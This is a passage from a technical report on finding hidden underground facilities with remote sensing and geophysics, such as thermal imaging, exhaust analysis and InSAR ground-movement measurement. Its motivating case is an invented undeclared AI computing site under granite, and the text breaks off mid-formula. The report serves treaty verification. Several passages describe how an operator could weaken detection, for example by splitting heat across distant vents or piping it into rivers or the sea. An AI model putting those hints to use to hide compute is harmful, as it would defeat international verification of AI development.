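# Finding underground facilities with geophysics and remote sensing

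## The signals an underground facility produces

An underground facility is a built, usable space below ground, from a shallow tunnel to a set of halls inside a mountain. Governments and armies build them because rock protects and hides what is inside. In *Characterization of Underground Facilities*, a study for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, Happer, Cornwall and colleagues (1999) attribute the spread of such sites in the 1990s to the Gulf War, which had shown that precision-guided weapons could destroy almost anything above ground. A newer worry is that proposed international limits on AI development depend on finding hidden compute, meaning large computing capacity that a state or firm has failed to declare as an agreement requires. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge underground sites a more likely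 way to cheat than sites on the seabed.

Cameras cannot see through rock, so searchers measure how an underground facility disturbs its surroundings. These disturbances are of two kinds, those that persist after the site shuts down and those that do not.

An underground facility produces some signals even when the power is off and the staff are away. Excavation replaces heavy rock with air, so gravity directly above is very slightly weaker. Air conducts electricity far worse than damp rock and carries sound far more slowly, so electric currents, radio pulses and seismic waves (vibrations travelling through the ground) change direction or strength where they meet a void. Muons, which are particles similar to electrons but heavier, form when cosmic rays hit the atmosphere, and they pass through an empty hall more easily than through the same thickness of rock. Steel in the lining and machinery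 distorts the Earth's magnetic field nearby. Construction also leaves an entrance, a road and a large amount of broken rock on the surface.

The other family of signals exists only while people are building or running the site. Machines turn electricity into heat, which has to leave, usually in air or water. Ventilation carries out gases and dust from the work inside. Fans, pumps and generators shake the rock, and the current in the supply cables creates a magnetic field. An operator can suppress all these signals during an inspection by switching the site off, although a computing centre would then have to stop computing. The operator can remove the signals from the void itself only by filling the halls in again.

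The ground above a tunnel starts to sink during digging and, as Happer and colleagues point out, can keep sinking for more than a year, so a searcher who arrives after the diggers have gone may still detect the movement. Construction is the noisiest period in a facility's life. A tunnel-boring machine runs at around a megawatt while pressed hard against the rock, while the fans and elevators of a finished site are likely to shake the surface much less.

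### Detection, characterization and the area to be searched

Detection means establishing that something artificial is below ground. Characterization means establishing its size, layout and function, which is usually harder. In the 1999 study's example, detecting the hum of an exhaust fan is of little use in itself, but locating the fan may show where the ducts and the adits (near-horizontal entrance tunnels) run, and those are the parts an attacker can reach. Function is harder still to establish, because images from above may help to find a facility and show the traffic around it but do not readily show what happens inside. The United States has had a dedicated body for this work, the Underground Facility Analysis Center, since 1997, and The Steady State's *Dismissing Our Intelligence Collection* describes its task as detecting, identifying, characterizing and assessing such sites. Detection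 alone would be of little use for an AI agreement, since a cavern can hold oil or a power station's turbines instead of computer chips.

The size of the search area matters as much as the aim. Wide-area search looks for unknown sites across a region or a country, while point confirmation tests a suspected site. Distance from the target also matters, because standoff methods work from more than about 1 km away, for instance from an aircraft or a satellite, while the comparison of methods in the 1999 study shows that many others need an instrument within roughly 100 m.

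A hypothetical heat survey shows why a method can be good at confirming a site but useless for finding one. Suppose an aircraft photographs the ground at night using a thermal camera with a resolution of 50 m, so each pixel records the average temperature of a square 50 m on a side. A ventilation outlet 10 m by 10 m is 25 °C warmer than the ground around it. The outlet fills one twenty-fifth of its pixel, so it raises the pixel's reading by 1 °C, which is the signal.

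Pixels without an outlet also vary in temperature because of wet soil, bare rock and tree cover. This variation is the background, with a standard deviation of, say, 0.5 °C. If the background follows a bell curve and the analyst flags every pixel at least 1 °C above average, about 2.3% of the pixels without an outlet will be flagged too, and each of those is a false alarm. A single suspect hill of one square kilometre has 400 pixels and produces about nine false alarms, which a team could visit in an afternoon. A search for the same outlet with the same camera over a region 100 km by 100 km covers four million pixels and produces about 91,000 false alarms.

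A higher threshold would miss more of these outlets, and the 1 °C threshold already misses half of them because the background lowers a reading as often as it raises it. Better resolution helps a lot. An outlet that fills a 10 m pixel stands out by the full 25 °C, which chance variation in the soil almost never reaches. Farm boilers and hot springs do reach it, and a better camera will not remove those false alarms.

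Backgrounds also differ greatly from place to place. Happer and colleagues put natural and man-made ground vibration between 10 and 100 Hz at anywhere from −40 to −80 decibels on the scale they use, depending on location and geology. That range is a factor of 10,000 in power, or 100 in the speed at which the ground moves. A pump that is easy to detect in a quiet valley can be undetectable beneath a town.

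### How deep, and how many

Most signals weaken with depth. The gravity effect of a small, compact void at the surface falls with the square of its depth, so doubling the depth makes the effect four times weaker. Doubling the depth of a small vibration source halves the amplitude at the surface, and absorption by the rock reduces it further. The overburden, the rock and soil between a facility's roof and the surface, therefore strongly affects how detectable the facility is.

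The usual public figures are two decades old and come from the National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005). It reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had identified about 10,000 hard and deeply buried targets in the territory of potential US adversaries. The Pentagon uses this term for any facility hardened against attack, including bunkers above ground. Many of the 10,000 are "cut and cover" structures, which are built in a trench and covered with soil, and their protection is equivalent to less than 3 m of concrete. The much harder sites, with cover equivalent to between 20 and 100 m of concrete, number in the hundreds.

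The National Research Council reports that many underground command complexes and missile tunnels lie between 100 and 400 m down, most of them at less than 250 m. A few reach 500 or even 700 m, in strong granite or limestone. One of its anonymous examples is a tunnel for short-range missiles in a valley 30 km from the nearest town, with two entrances and 120 m of soil, weathered rock and limestone over the working area. Another is a reserve command post in a mountain of quartzite sandstone, 400 to 700 m below the surface, with two horizontal entrances 7 m and 9 m wide and a vertical shaft.

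The same report estimated that about 20% of the 10,000 had a major strategic function, such as leadership protection or work on weapons of mass destruction. It also estimated that over half of these strategic sites were in or near urban areas, where the background is worse for nearly every method.

The count covers only facilities that American intelligence had found. Known strategic sites were increasing by about 10% a year, and the Council attributed most of the increase to discovery rather than new construction. With about 2,000 strategic sites, that implies that more than a hundred existing sites were being discovered each year. A 2001 report to Congress by the Departments of Defense and Energy, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *How Many Rogue State Hard and Deeply Buried Targets?* (2005), put known and suspected strategic sites at more than 1,400, which is consistent with this rate, since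 four years of 10% growth would bring 1,400 to about 2,050. That report already gave the overall total as "more than 10,000", so the headline number probably dates from 2001 or earlier.

No newer official total seems to be public, though the subject still gets attention. The Washington Times (2025) reported on a Pentagon advisory board's study of how to strike underground targets, but the board's public summary gave no details.

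### The reference facility

Methods are hard to compare when each has been shown to work on a different tunnel, so the following chapters apply every method to one invented site, the reference facility. It has four parallel halls in granite, each 20 m wide, 15 m high and 200 m long, spaced 60 m apart centre to centre. The halls' centres lie 150 m below level ground. The site draws 100 MW of electricity and has a single access tunnel 8 m wide.

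Each hall has a volume of 20 × 15 × 200 = 60,000 cubic metres, so the four together make 240,000 cubic metres, excluding the tunnel. At 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre, the builders would have to remove and dump about 650,000 tonnes of granite. Seen from above, the halls and the 40 m walls of rock between them fill a square 200 m on a side. The roofs are 7.5 m above the centres, so the overburden is 142.5 m, which is towards the shallower end of the Council's range for command complexes and missile tunnels.

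A 100 MW site would have been close to the frontier of AI computing in 2024 and is small by the standards of late 2026. The usual unit of comparison is NVIDIA's H100 chip. Patel and Nishball (2024) estimated in *100,000 H100 Clusters* that 100,000 of them need about 150 MW, counting 700 W for each chip, about 575 W for its share of the rest of the server, and roughly another 10% for storage, switches and other equipment. These figures add up to 140 MW, so Patel and Nishball seem to have rounded up generously. NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* gives a maximum of 10.2 kW for a server with eight H100s, or about 128 MW for 100,000 chips, not counting other equipment. These estimates of roughly 130 to 150 MW cover only "IT power", the consumption of the computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies IT power by 1.2 to 1.4 to account for cooling and other losses and get the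 peak draw of a whole site.

The reference facility, with 100 MW of total power, has 71 to 83 MW for computing, enough for about 50,000 to 57,000 H100s. Newer chips do more per watt. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI data centres from satellite images and permits, estimates that the largest site on its list, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1,475,000 H100s on 1,246 MW of IT power. At that efficiency the reference facility would match 85,000 to 99,000 H100s, compared with a world record for a single site of 100,000 in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. A builder without access to the best American chips would get less. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's own chips and gets the equivalent of 81,000 H100s from 170 MW. At that efficiency the reference facility would match 34,000 to 40,000.

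The record has since doubled about every seven months. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, follows Colossus 2 on the list at 1,037 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene is next at 824 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated 6 November, still ranked Colossus 2 second at 946 MW. Epoch expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time, so the order at the top is uncertain. But the sites' capacity is clearly comparable to a large city's average use, which is about 800 MW for San Diego. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports a separate International Energy Agency count in which 93 large AI sites grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years.

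Putting a site like Colossus 2 underground at the same density would take about fifteen reference facilities, or 3.6 million cubic metres of excavation. A cheat might well build something smaller. The reference facility is deliberately modest in size, because a method that detects it should also detect anything bigger at the same depth.

Power matters for detection because nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat. Epoch AI recognises data centres on the surface by their cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. Rock can hide the generators and the substation, but the generators still need air and an exhaust, electricity has to reach the site, and up to 100 MW of heat has to escape. The heat output will often be lower, since data centres typically draw 60 to 80% of their capacity on average.

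The table lists the signals with what an instrument records in each case.

| Signal | When it exists | Quantity measured | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing mass of the halls | Always | Strength of gravity, in microgals (one is about a billionth of Earth's gravity), or its change with distance, in eotvos (one is 0.1 microgal per metre) | Gravimeter; gravity gradiometer |
| Less rock in the path of muons | Always | Number of muons arriving from each direction | Muon detector placed below or beside the target |
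| Electrical contrast between void and rock | Always | Resistance of the ground to current; echoes of radio pulses | Electrodes or induction coils; ground-penetrating radar |
| Mechanical contrast between void and rock | Always | Arrival time and strength of seismic waves from a hammer, vibrating truck or explosion | Geophones (ground-vibration sensors) |
| Steel in lining and machinery | Always | Distortion of the Earth's magnetic field | Magnetometer |
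| Entrance, road and dumped rock | From the start of digging | Shape and appearance of the surface, and changes in them | Optical and radar cameras on aircraft or satellites |
| Sinking of the ground | During digging and for some time after | Change in the distance between satellite and ground | Radar satellite, by comparing images from different dates (InSAR) |
| Waste heat | While running | Infrared radiation from ground, water or outlets | Thermal infrared camera |
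| Exhaust air | While building or running | Gases and particles in the air, or the wavelengths of light they absorb | Air sampler; spectrometer |
| Vibration of machinery | While building or running | Speed of ground motion at each frequency | Geophones; laser vibrometer |
| Electric current | While building or running | Alternating magnetic field around cables and equipment | Magnetometer; induction coil |

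## Thermal infrared imaging and exhaust air

A computing site must shed heat, which infrared cameras can detect. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates its feasibility as high and suggests looking for sites whose temperature barely changes through the day, because the chips run and need cooling around the clock. Both judgments suit buildings on the surface, but an infrared camera cannot see halls under 142.5 m of granite, so a searcher has to look for the place where the heat comes out.

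### What a thermal satellite measures

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and gives off more as it warms. Ground at ordinary temperatures radiates most strongly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres, some twenty times that of visible light. Air is fairly transparent between about 8 and 13 micrometres (the long-wave band) and across much of the range from 3.5 to 5 micrometres (the mid-wave band). A thermal satellite records the radiation that reaches it in one of these bands, and analysts convert it to a temperature. That temperature applies only to the top fraction of a millimetre of the surface in view, which may be grass, a roof or the grille over a ventilation shaft.

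The conversion to temperature needs corrections for water vapour and emissivity. Water vapour in the air absorbs some of the radiation and adds some of its own. Emissivity, the share of the theoretical maximum that a material radiates at a given temperature, varies between materials. Near 11 micrometres, an error of one percentage point in emissivity shifts the calculated temperature by about 0.7 °C. Bare metal has a low emissivity and mostly reflects the cold sky, so a shiny grille with hot air blowing through it can look colder than the field around it.

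Pixel size depends on wavelength, because a telescope of a given width resolves less detail at longer wavelengths. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite with 3.5 m pixels, orbits at 512 km, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Satellite* record. Resolving 3.5 m detail from that height requires a mirror about 0.7 m wide at 4 micrometres, in the mid-wave band, but about 2 m wide at 11 micrometres. This is probably why the satellite uses the mid-wave band. However, the ground reflects a good deal of mid-wave sunlight, which contaminates daytime readings.

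The free public sensors are much coarser. *Downscaling land surface temperature data using edge detection* (2026) gives a resolution of 100 m for the thermal cameras on the American Landsat 8 and 9 satellites, and 70 m for ECOSTRESS, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station since 2018. Each Landsat satellite returns to a given place every 16 days. ECOSTRESS passes over a site at irregular intervals and varying hours, but the station's orbit never takes it much beyond 52 degrees of latitude.

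Variation in ground temperature usually limits detection more than camera sensitivity does. A good thermal camera can distinguish differences of around a tenth of a degree, but the ground varies by more than that from one pixel to the next.

Exhaust heat is easier to pick out at night than at noon. The blogger Andy Masley estimates that roofs and paving are 20 to 35 °C hotter than grass on a sunny day, so at noon any barn could be mistaken for a hot vent. Late at night, most of the sun's heat has gone but heat from machines remains. HotSat-2 crosses the equator at noon on one half of its orbit and at midnight on the other, so it can take both images. A spot that is equally warm in both is worth investigating.

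Clouds cover about 67% of the Earth's surface at any moment, according to *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature* (2026). When cloud covers a site, an infrared camera measures the temperature of the cloud top instead of the ground. If the sky over a site were clear on one pass in three, a single Landsat satellite would get a usable view about once every 48 days. Microwave sensors can see through cloud, but their pixels are typically kilometres wide. No infrared camera in orbit can monitor a site "regardless of weather", although SatVu, the British company that owns HotSat-2, advertises this in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026).

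A HotSat scene covers 16 square kilometres, according to the same sales page. That is easily enough for a suspect hill, but a region 100 km by 100 km would take 625 scenes, all cloud-free and preferably taken at night. Imagery is also scarce. eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu* records that HotSat-1 worked only from June to December 2023, and SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reports that HotSat-2 entered commercial service on 29 June 2026. SatVu plans to launch a third satellite in 2026 and eventually to have ten, enough for up to 20 passes a day, according to Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer*.

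### Heat through the rock

Heat moves through solid rock by conduction, and the time it takes grows with the square of the distance. A rough estimate is the distance squared divided by the rock's thermal diffusivity, a measure of how quickly temperature changes spread, which is about one millionth of a square metre per second for granite. Heat from a facility 150 m deep would therefore take about 22,500 ÷ 0.000001 = 22.5 billion seconds, or roughly 700 years, to reach the surface, which is longer than any arms agreement will last. The same formula gives about three years for 10 m and about 100 days for 3 m, so heat from a shallow cut-and-cover bunker can reach the surface within a season or so.

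Even after 700 years, heat conducted from the halls would produce little signal at the surface. Suppose the reference facility keeps its halls at 40 °C and the ground surface averages 10 °C. Granite has a thermal conductivity of about 2.5 watts per metre per degree, so with 142.5 metres of rock above the halls, at most 2.5 × 30 ÷ 142.5 = 0.5 watts would flow up through each square metre. Masley estimates that open ground loses an extra 10 to 15 watts per square metre for every degree it warms. The ground above the halls would therefore be about 0.05 °C warmer, a tenth of the natural variation assumed in the earlier heat survey.

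Rock also conducts heat away slowly. After a year of operation, the walls, floors and ceilings of the four halls would together absorb around 0.4 MW, less than half a percent of the heat the site produces, and the rate would keep falling as the nearby rock warmed. Groundwater flowing through fractures can carry heat away faster, so an unexplained warm spring near a suspect hill would be worth visiting. Without such flow, nearly all of the 100 MW has to leave through an opening or a pipe.

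### The reference facility's vent

This estimate assumes that the reference facility runs at full power and releases 80 of its 100 MW as warm air through a single shaft and the rest into water. The air flow is the heat carried by the air each second divided by the product of the air's density, heat capacity and temperature rise. For a rise of 20 °C this is 80,000,000 ÷ (1.2 × 1,005 × 20), or about 3,300 cubic metres a second, enough to fill one of the halls in 18 seconds.

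The access tunnel cannot carry that much air. If the tunnel is 8 m high as well as 8 m wide, the air would have to move through it at about 52 m/s (187 km/h). The builders need a separate exhaust shaft and another opening of similar size to draw air in. A 20 m by 20 m outlet lowers the speed to about 8 m/s, which is reasonable for large fans.

Measurements at surface sites suggest that a 20 °C rise is on the high side. ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes how David Sailor and colleagues at Arizona State University drove cars fitted with fast-response thermometers around four data centres of 36 to 169 MW near Phoenix. The data centres' air-cooled condensers blew out air 8 to 14 °C warmer than the surroundings. With a 14 °C rise, the reference facility would need about 4,700 cubic metres of air a second. An underground operator has to push this air through long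 shafts, and would probably accept hotter exhaust to move less of it.

The satellite detects the surfaces that the exhaust air warms, such as the grille, the fans and the top of the shaft, because the air itself is nearly transparent at the camera's wavelengths. Suppose these surfaces reach the temperature of the exhaust and are painted, so that their emissivity is close to that of the ground. The vent covers 400 square metres, so it fills several whole pixels of a 3.5 m image, and each of them appears 20 °C warmer than the surroundings. A 100 m pixel covers 10,000 square metres, so the vent fills 4% of it and raises its measured temperature by 0.8 °C.

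The table uses the same region and background as the earlier survey, but here the analyst flags every pixel that reads at least as warm as one containing the whole vent.

| Sensor | Thermal pixel | When it passes | Share of a pixel the vent fills | Contrast | False alarms from random variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | Every 16 days each, mid-morning | 4% | 0.8 °C | About 55,000 |
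| ECOSTRESS | 70 m | Irregular, at any hour | 8% | 1.6 °C | About 1,100 |
| HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | On order, noon or midnight | 100% | 20 °C | Practically none |

The ECOSTRESS figure overstates the instrument's performance, because real ground produces far more extreme readings than a bell curve predicts, and a vent at the corner of four pixels gives each only a quarter of its signal. The HotSat-2 figure doesn't account for bakeries, greenhouses and other places that are just as warm. But at 3.5 m resolution an analyst can see the shape of the warm object, and a hot square on an empty hillside has few other likely explanations.

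If the air speed stays the same, halving the temperature rise to 10 °C doubles the air flow and therefore the vent area that the site needs. The 3.5 m pixels then show 10 °C, but the 100 m pixel still shows 0.8 °C, because a vent twice as large at half the contrast gives the same average. In a coarse image, the signal depends only on the power and the air speed, as long as the whole vent fits in one pixel. An operator can reduce the signal in that pixel by splitting the heat among distant vents or piping it away.

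The operator might prefer to put all the heat into water. Absorbing 80 MW with a 10 °C rise takes about 1.9 cubic metres of water a second. If the site discharges this into a river that carries 20 cubic metres a second, the river warms by about 1 °C after mixing, and by much more near the outfall. Discharge into the sea causes less warming. Teague and colleagues calculate the warming of a coastal current by dividing the heat by the volume of water flowing past. On their formula, 80 MW released into a layer 10 m deep and 100 m wide, moving at 0.17 m/s, warms it by 0.12 °C, well inside the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C that they cite for the calmer ocean basins. Still water warms more, by about 1.3 °C for the same 80 MW with their figures for a lake in summer.

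Satellites can track warm water on a larger scale. Teague and colleagues cite a study that used Landsat and a weather satellite with even coarser resolution to follow the plume of a South Korean nuclear plant of about 5,900 MW for up to 100 km. They doubt that HotSat-2 can track smaller discharges, because measuring the absolute temperature of the sea takes two channels near 11 and 12 micrometres, which the satellite lacks. That objection seems weaker for a river outfall, where the searcher only needs to see that one patch is warmer than the water upstream in the same image.

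### What thermal images of data centres have shown

The best-known example is a 3.5 m resolution thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) says the image clearly shows which rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards were active and which were dormant. SatVu did not name the site, but the Space.com article *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Riot Platforms has a 700 MW mine in the town. The article also infers that HotSat-1 took the image in 2023, since no other SatVu satellite had flown, so the "near-real-time" activity that SatVu described was probably two years old. SatVu, which sells these images, published no figures for the mine's power consumption that day, so outsiders cannot check how well the heat matched the load.

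SatVu also tells investors that its images can show when a data centre starts operating, days or weeks before the owner announces it. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) supports this with the example of a Cuban oil refinery, which HotSat-2 photographed on 25 April 2026, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. The claim is quite plausible, because detecting that a known plant has started operating is about the easiest task for a thermal camera.

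Independent groups have also used thermal images to check whether facilities are running. Stanford researchers combined HotSat-1 images of nuclear sites with ordinary satellite photographs and open sources, and concluded that a North Korean reactor thought to be dormant was probably running again, according to Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024). In Memphis, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), an advocacy group, photographed xAI's Colossus 1 site from the air and counted 35 gas turbines. The mayor said that only 15 were running. In April 2025, a second flight with a thermal camera found more than 30 of them hot, according to SELC's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025) puts the count at 33. Journalists later flew a thermal drone at the company's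 second Memphis site, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. The Memphis flights are the best evidence available because they contradicted a specific public claim, but they used low-flying cameras and only had to show whether each turbine was on or off.

Measuring load is much harder, because the heat leaving a vent depends on air speed as well as temperature, and satellites cannot measure the air speed. A vent with exhaust 20 °C warmer than its surroundings could carry 80 MW if the air moves at 8 m/s, but only 40 MW at 4 m/s. Many cooling systems slow their fans when the computers are less busy, so the exhaust stays at about the same temperature as the load falls. A fair test would compare many thermal images of one site with its metered power consumption at the same times, but no independent test of this kind seems to be public.

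Epoch AI uses thermal images from drones to help determine when a site is operating and what equipment it has. It estimates power by counting and measuring cooling units and their fans in ordinary photographs. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, its estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. The method estimates how much power a site could draw, and it works only if the cooling units are outdoors. Epoch notes that standard Amazon data centres, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, have no obvious cooling fans outside. An underground site would at least have to hide its vents as well.

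*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026) reports a widely shared result: in satellite data, the land around data centres was on average 2 °C warmer after they opened, with an effect as far as 10 km away. Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory firm, reads the paper as implicitly blaming waste heat. If waste heat were the cause, someone could find a computing site in free, low-resolution images from the warmth of its surroundings alone.

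Masley argues that the satellites were mostly measuring new roofs and car parks. The study's pixels were 500 m to 1 km across, and replacing 25,000 square metres of grass with surfaces 20 °C hotter is enough to warm a 500 m pixel by 2 °C. Waste heat is too weak to explain the result. Spreading all of a 100 MW site's heat over a circle of 1.6 km radius gives 12.5 watts per square metre, while the study's warming of 1.5 °C at that distance would need at least 15. Most of the heat rises and blows away, so Masley's more realistic estimate of the warming is 0.02 to 0.05 °C. He concedes that he cannot explain why the temperature jumps at about the time a site opens instead of rising gradually during construction.

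The waste heat calculation holds either way, and it implies that a buried site would be hard to detect by its heat. Such a site adds few roofs, so it would also lack the misleading signal that roofs produce.

### Watching the exhaust from the ground

Hot air bends light slightly, which makes the view behind it wobble. Writing for JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, Happer and colleagues proposed using this shimmer to spot exhaust from underground sites. They considered a plume 3 m thick and 30 °C warmer than the surrounding air, with the temperature change concentrated in an edge 0.3 m wide. They estimated that it would deflect light by about a thousandth of a radian, or 1 m over 1 km.

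An observer 3 km from the vent looks past it, through a lens 6 cm wide, at a hillside 10 km away. The apparent movement of a point on the hillside is visible if it is well above the smallest movement the lens can resolve. Happer and colleagues put the ratio of the two at 110, but their own inputs give 70. They also overstate how strongly air bends light, by a factor of three or four. Correcting this lowers the ratio to about 20, or about 13 for the reference facility's cooler exhaust, so the movement is still visible.

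The method needs a distant background, because the apparent shift grows with the distance between the plume and the background. From above, the background is the ground a few metres below the plume. The same lens on an aircraft at 10 km, with 5 m between the hot air and the ground, would give a ratio of roughly 0.01. The observer therefore has to be near ground level, within a few kilometres of the vent, with a clear view past it. The estimate also ignores the shimmer that sunshine produces over any warm field, so the best hours are probably before dawn, when there is enough light to see the hillside.

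Ordinary thermometers can detect exhaust heat at closer range. Sailor's team found that air downwind of the Phoenix data centres was 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer than air upwind on average, and up to 2.2 °C warmer. They could detect the difference up to about 500 m from the perimeter. Air from a large shaft may rise more steeply than air from rooftop fans, which would shorten this distance.

### What the exhaust contains

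Each gas absorbs light at its own set of wavelengths, so an instrument that splits the light passing through a plume can identify the gases in it. Happer and colleagues rated this kind of spectroscopy "promising" and thought it possible from aircraft or satellites. The molecules of most interest have thousands of weak absorption lines, so a measurement at any one wavelength reveals little. They proposed a filter that matches the whole pattern of lines at once, much as a radio receiver can pick a known code out of noise.

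Happer and colleagues were interested in detecting weapons plants. Making nerve agents and separating plutonium from spent reactor fuel both require characteristic solvents, and uranium oxide has a distinctive colour spectrum. Some of these substances also settle on the ground around a plant and fluoresce in sunlight. They suggested looking for this fluorescence at the narrow wavelengths where the sun is dark, although even on optimistic assumptions it would be about 10,000 times weaker than the sunlit scene.

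A computing centre does no chemistry, so most of this list disappears. If the electricity comes from the grid, the exhaust is warm, filtered air. The main exceptions come from the equipment around the computers:

- Generators are by far the most conspicuous. Gas turbines with an efficiency of 38% would have to burn about 260 MW of fuel to supply 100 MW, and would give off some 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide an hour along with nitrogen oxides. They would also add 160 MW of heat to the 100 MW from the computers. Backup diesels run only for tests and power cuts.
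- Refrigerant leaks slowly from cooling machines. If the chillers held 20 tonnes of the common refrigerant HFC-134a and lost 3% a year, the exhaust would contain about 1.4 parts per billion, roughly ten times the level in ordinary air. A sample from the vent would show this in a laboratory. Supermarkets and cold stores leak the same gas.
- Water vapour comes from cooling by evaporation. Removing 80 MW this way uses about 2,800 tonnes of water a day. It lowers the temperature of the exhaust and so weakens the infrared signal, but in cold weather the vapour condenses into a white cloud that an ordinary camera can see.

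Chemical analysis of the exhaust may still help characterize a facility by ruling out other uses. Most plants that give off tens of megawatts of heat also emit chemicals, such as combustion gases from a power station or fluorides from an aluminium smelter. If a vent releases that much heat in clean air, day and night and in all seasons, there are few ordinary explanations apart from computing, though the computers could be mining bitcoin.

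## Satellite radar measurement of ground movement

Clouds block thermal cameras but hardly affect radar, and a radar satellite covers much more ground. One image from Sentinel-1, the European Space Agency's free radar mission, is about 250 km wide and covers the whole 100 km by 100 km search region. Neither infrared nor radar from orbit can penetrate 142.5 m of granite, but InSAR (interferometric synthetic aperture radar) can measure whether the surface above a new void has sunk by comparing radar images taken on different dates.

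### From two images to millimetres

A radar satellite sends out pulses of microwaves and combines the echoes it collects along its path, as if it had one very long antenna. For each pixel it records the strength of the echo and its phase, which is the point in its cycle at which the wave returns. Sentinel-1's waves are 55.6 mm long, so if the ground moves 27.8 mm away from the satellite, the round trip grows by a full wavelength and the phase is the same as before.

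An analyst subtracts the phase of one image from the phase of the other, pixel by pixel. The movement equals the phase difference in radians times the wavelength, divided by 4π, so a quarter of a cycle corresponds to about 7 mm. On a map, the differences appear as coloured bands called fringes, each representing about 28 mm of movement. Happer and colleagues reproduce an example from the Landers earthquake in California, in which the fringes are closest together near the epicentre, where the ground moved most.

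Phase repeats every cycle, so a movement of 28 mm looks the same as no movement. The analyst has to count fringes outwards from a presumably stable place. The count fails where neighbouring pixels differ by more than half a cycle.

The method measures only movement along the satellite's line of sight. Sentinel-1 views the ground at about 39° from the vertical near the middle of its image, so ground that sinks by 10 mm moves only 7.8 mm farther from the satellite. Sideways movement also changes this distance. Combining measurements from northbound and southbound passes, which view the site from opposite sides, separates sinking from east–west movement.

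Movement is only one of five contributions to the phase difference listed in *An Underground Goaf Locating Framework Based on D-InSAR* (2025), a study of collapsed coal workings. The other four are errors:

- The satellite never returns to exactly the same position, which produces regular stripes even over flat ground. Precise orbit data remove most of them.
- Hills add a pattern of their own when the two viewpoints differ. The analyst calculates it from an elevation map and subtracts it.
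- Water vapour slows the waves, and a damp day can imitate a centimetre or more of movement. Vapour usually varies gradually across a landscape, so the coal study ignored it over its small area. Over larger areas analysts average many images, because the weather changes at random between dates while settlement persists.
- Random noise remains, and averaging neighbouring pixels reduces it. According to Happer and colleagues, this typically makes the resolution 2 to 10 times coarser.

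### Forest, snow and coherence

A pixel several metres wide contains thousands of stones, twigs and leaves, and the satellite records the sum of their echoes. If they all sink together, the phase of that sum shifts by an amount that depends on how far they sank. If they move relative to each other by a centimetre or so, the phase changes at random and can't be used to measure the sinking.

Coherence measures how well the two images still match, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. The analyst calculates it over a block of a few tens of pixels. Bare rock and buildings can stay coherent for years. A forest can lose coherence between one pass and the next, because wind and growth rearrange the leaves and branches that reflect the waves. *Evaluating Ground Deformation in Low-Coherence Agricultural Areas Using Multi-Temporal InSAR Analysis* (Ma, Haghshenas Haghighi and Motagh, 2026)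 describes the same difficulty on farmland.

Longer radar waves pass through leaves and reach the trunks and the ground. Japan's PALSAR radar uses waves about 24 cm long and stays coherent over vegetation much better than Sentinel-1. But each of its fringes represents about 12 cm of movement, so a movement of a few millimetres changes the phase by only a few hundredths of a cycle.

Dry snow slows the radar waves. By the standard formula, a fresh layer 10 cm thick adds about 1 cm to the apparent distance, roughly a third of a Sentinel-1 fringe. Uneven snow adds a different amount from spot to spot, which also scrambles the echo. Wet snow absorbs the waves before they reach the ground. In practice, searchers in cold countries discard winter images and compare one summer with the next.

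### Persistent scatterers and their accuracy

Even in a landscape with poor coherence, some objects, such as houses, bridges, street lights and rock outcrops, return a strong and steady echo for years. Analysts call these objects persistent scatterers and find them by dividing the variation in each pixel's brightness over a series of images by its average brightness, then keeping the pixels with a low ratio. They then follow the phase of each point through the series and fit a line to its movement.

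Using more images makes the measurement more accurate. Suppose each image gives a point's position with a random error of 5 mm, mostly from water vapour. A satellite that passes every 12 days takes about 61 images in two years. The error in the fitted rate of movement is then 5 × √(12 ÷ 61) ÷ 2, or about 1.1 mm a year, which amounts to about 2.2 mm over the two years. Ibarrola, Sala and colleagues (2022), who work for Sixense, which offers the service, claim "millimetric precision" for such measurements in *Advanced monitoring system from space for long linear transport infrastructure*. Their claim is consistent with this estimate where good scatterers exist, but a wooded hillside may have none.

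### Why tunnelling lowers the surface

Tunnellers always remove slightly more ground than the finished tunnel occupies. Some of the excess comes from ground squeezing in at the face and sides, and the rest from the gap a machine leaves around the lining. The ground above sinks to fill the space, forming a shallow trough at the surface. *Settlements around tunnels in soil* (1978) attributes about half of the lost ground to the tunnelling shield, which cuts too wide and ploughs through the soil. The next largest source was incomplete filling of the gap behind the shield.

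Across the line of the tunnel, the trough has roughly the shape of a bell curve:

S(x) = S_max × exp(−x² ÷ 2i²)

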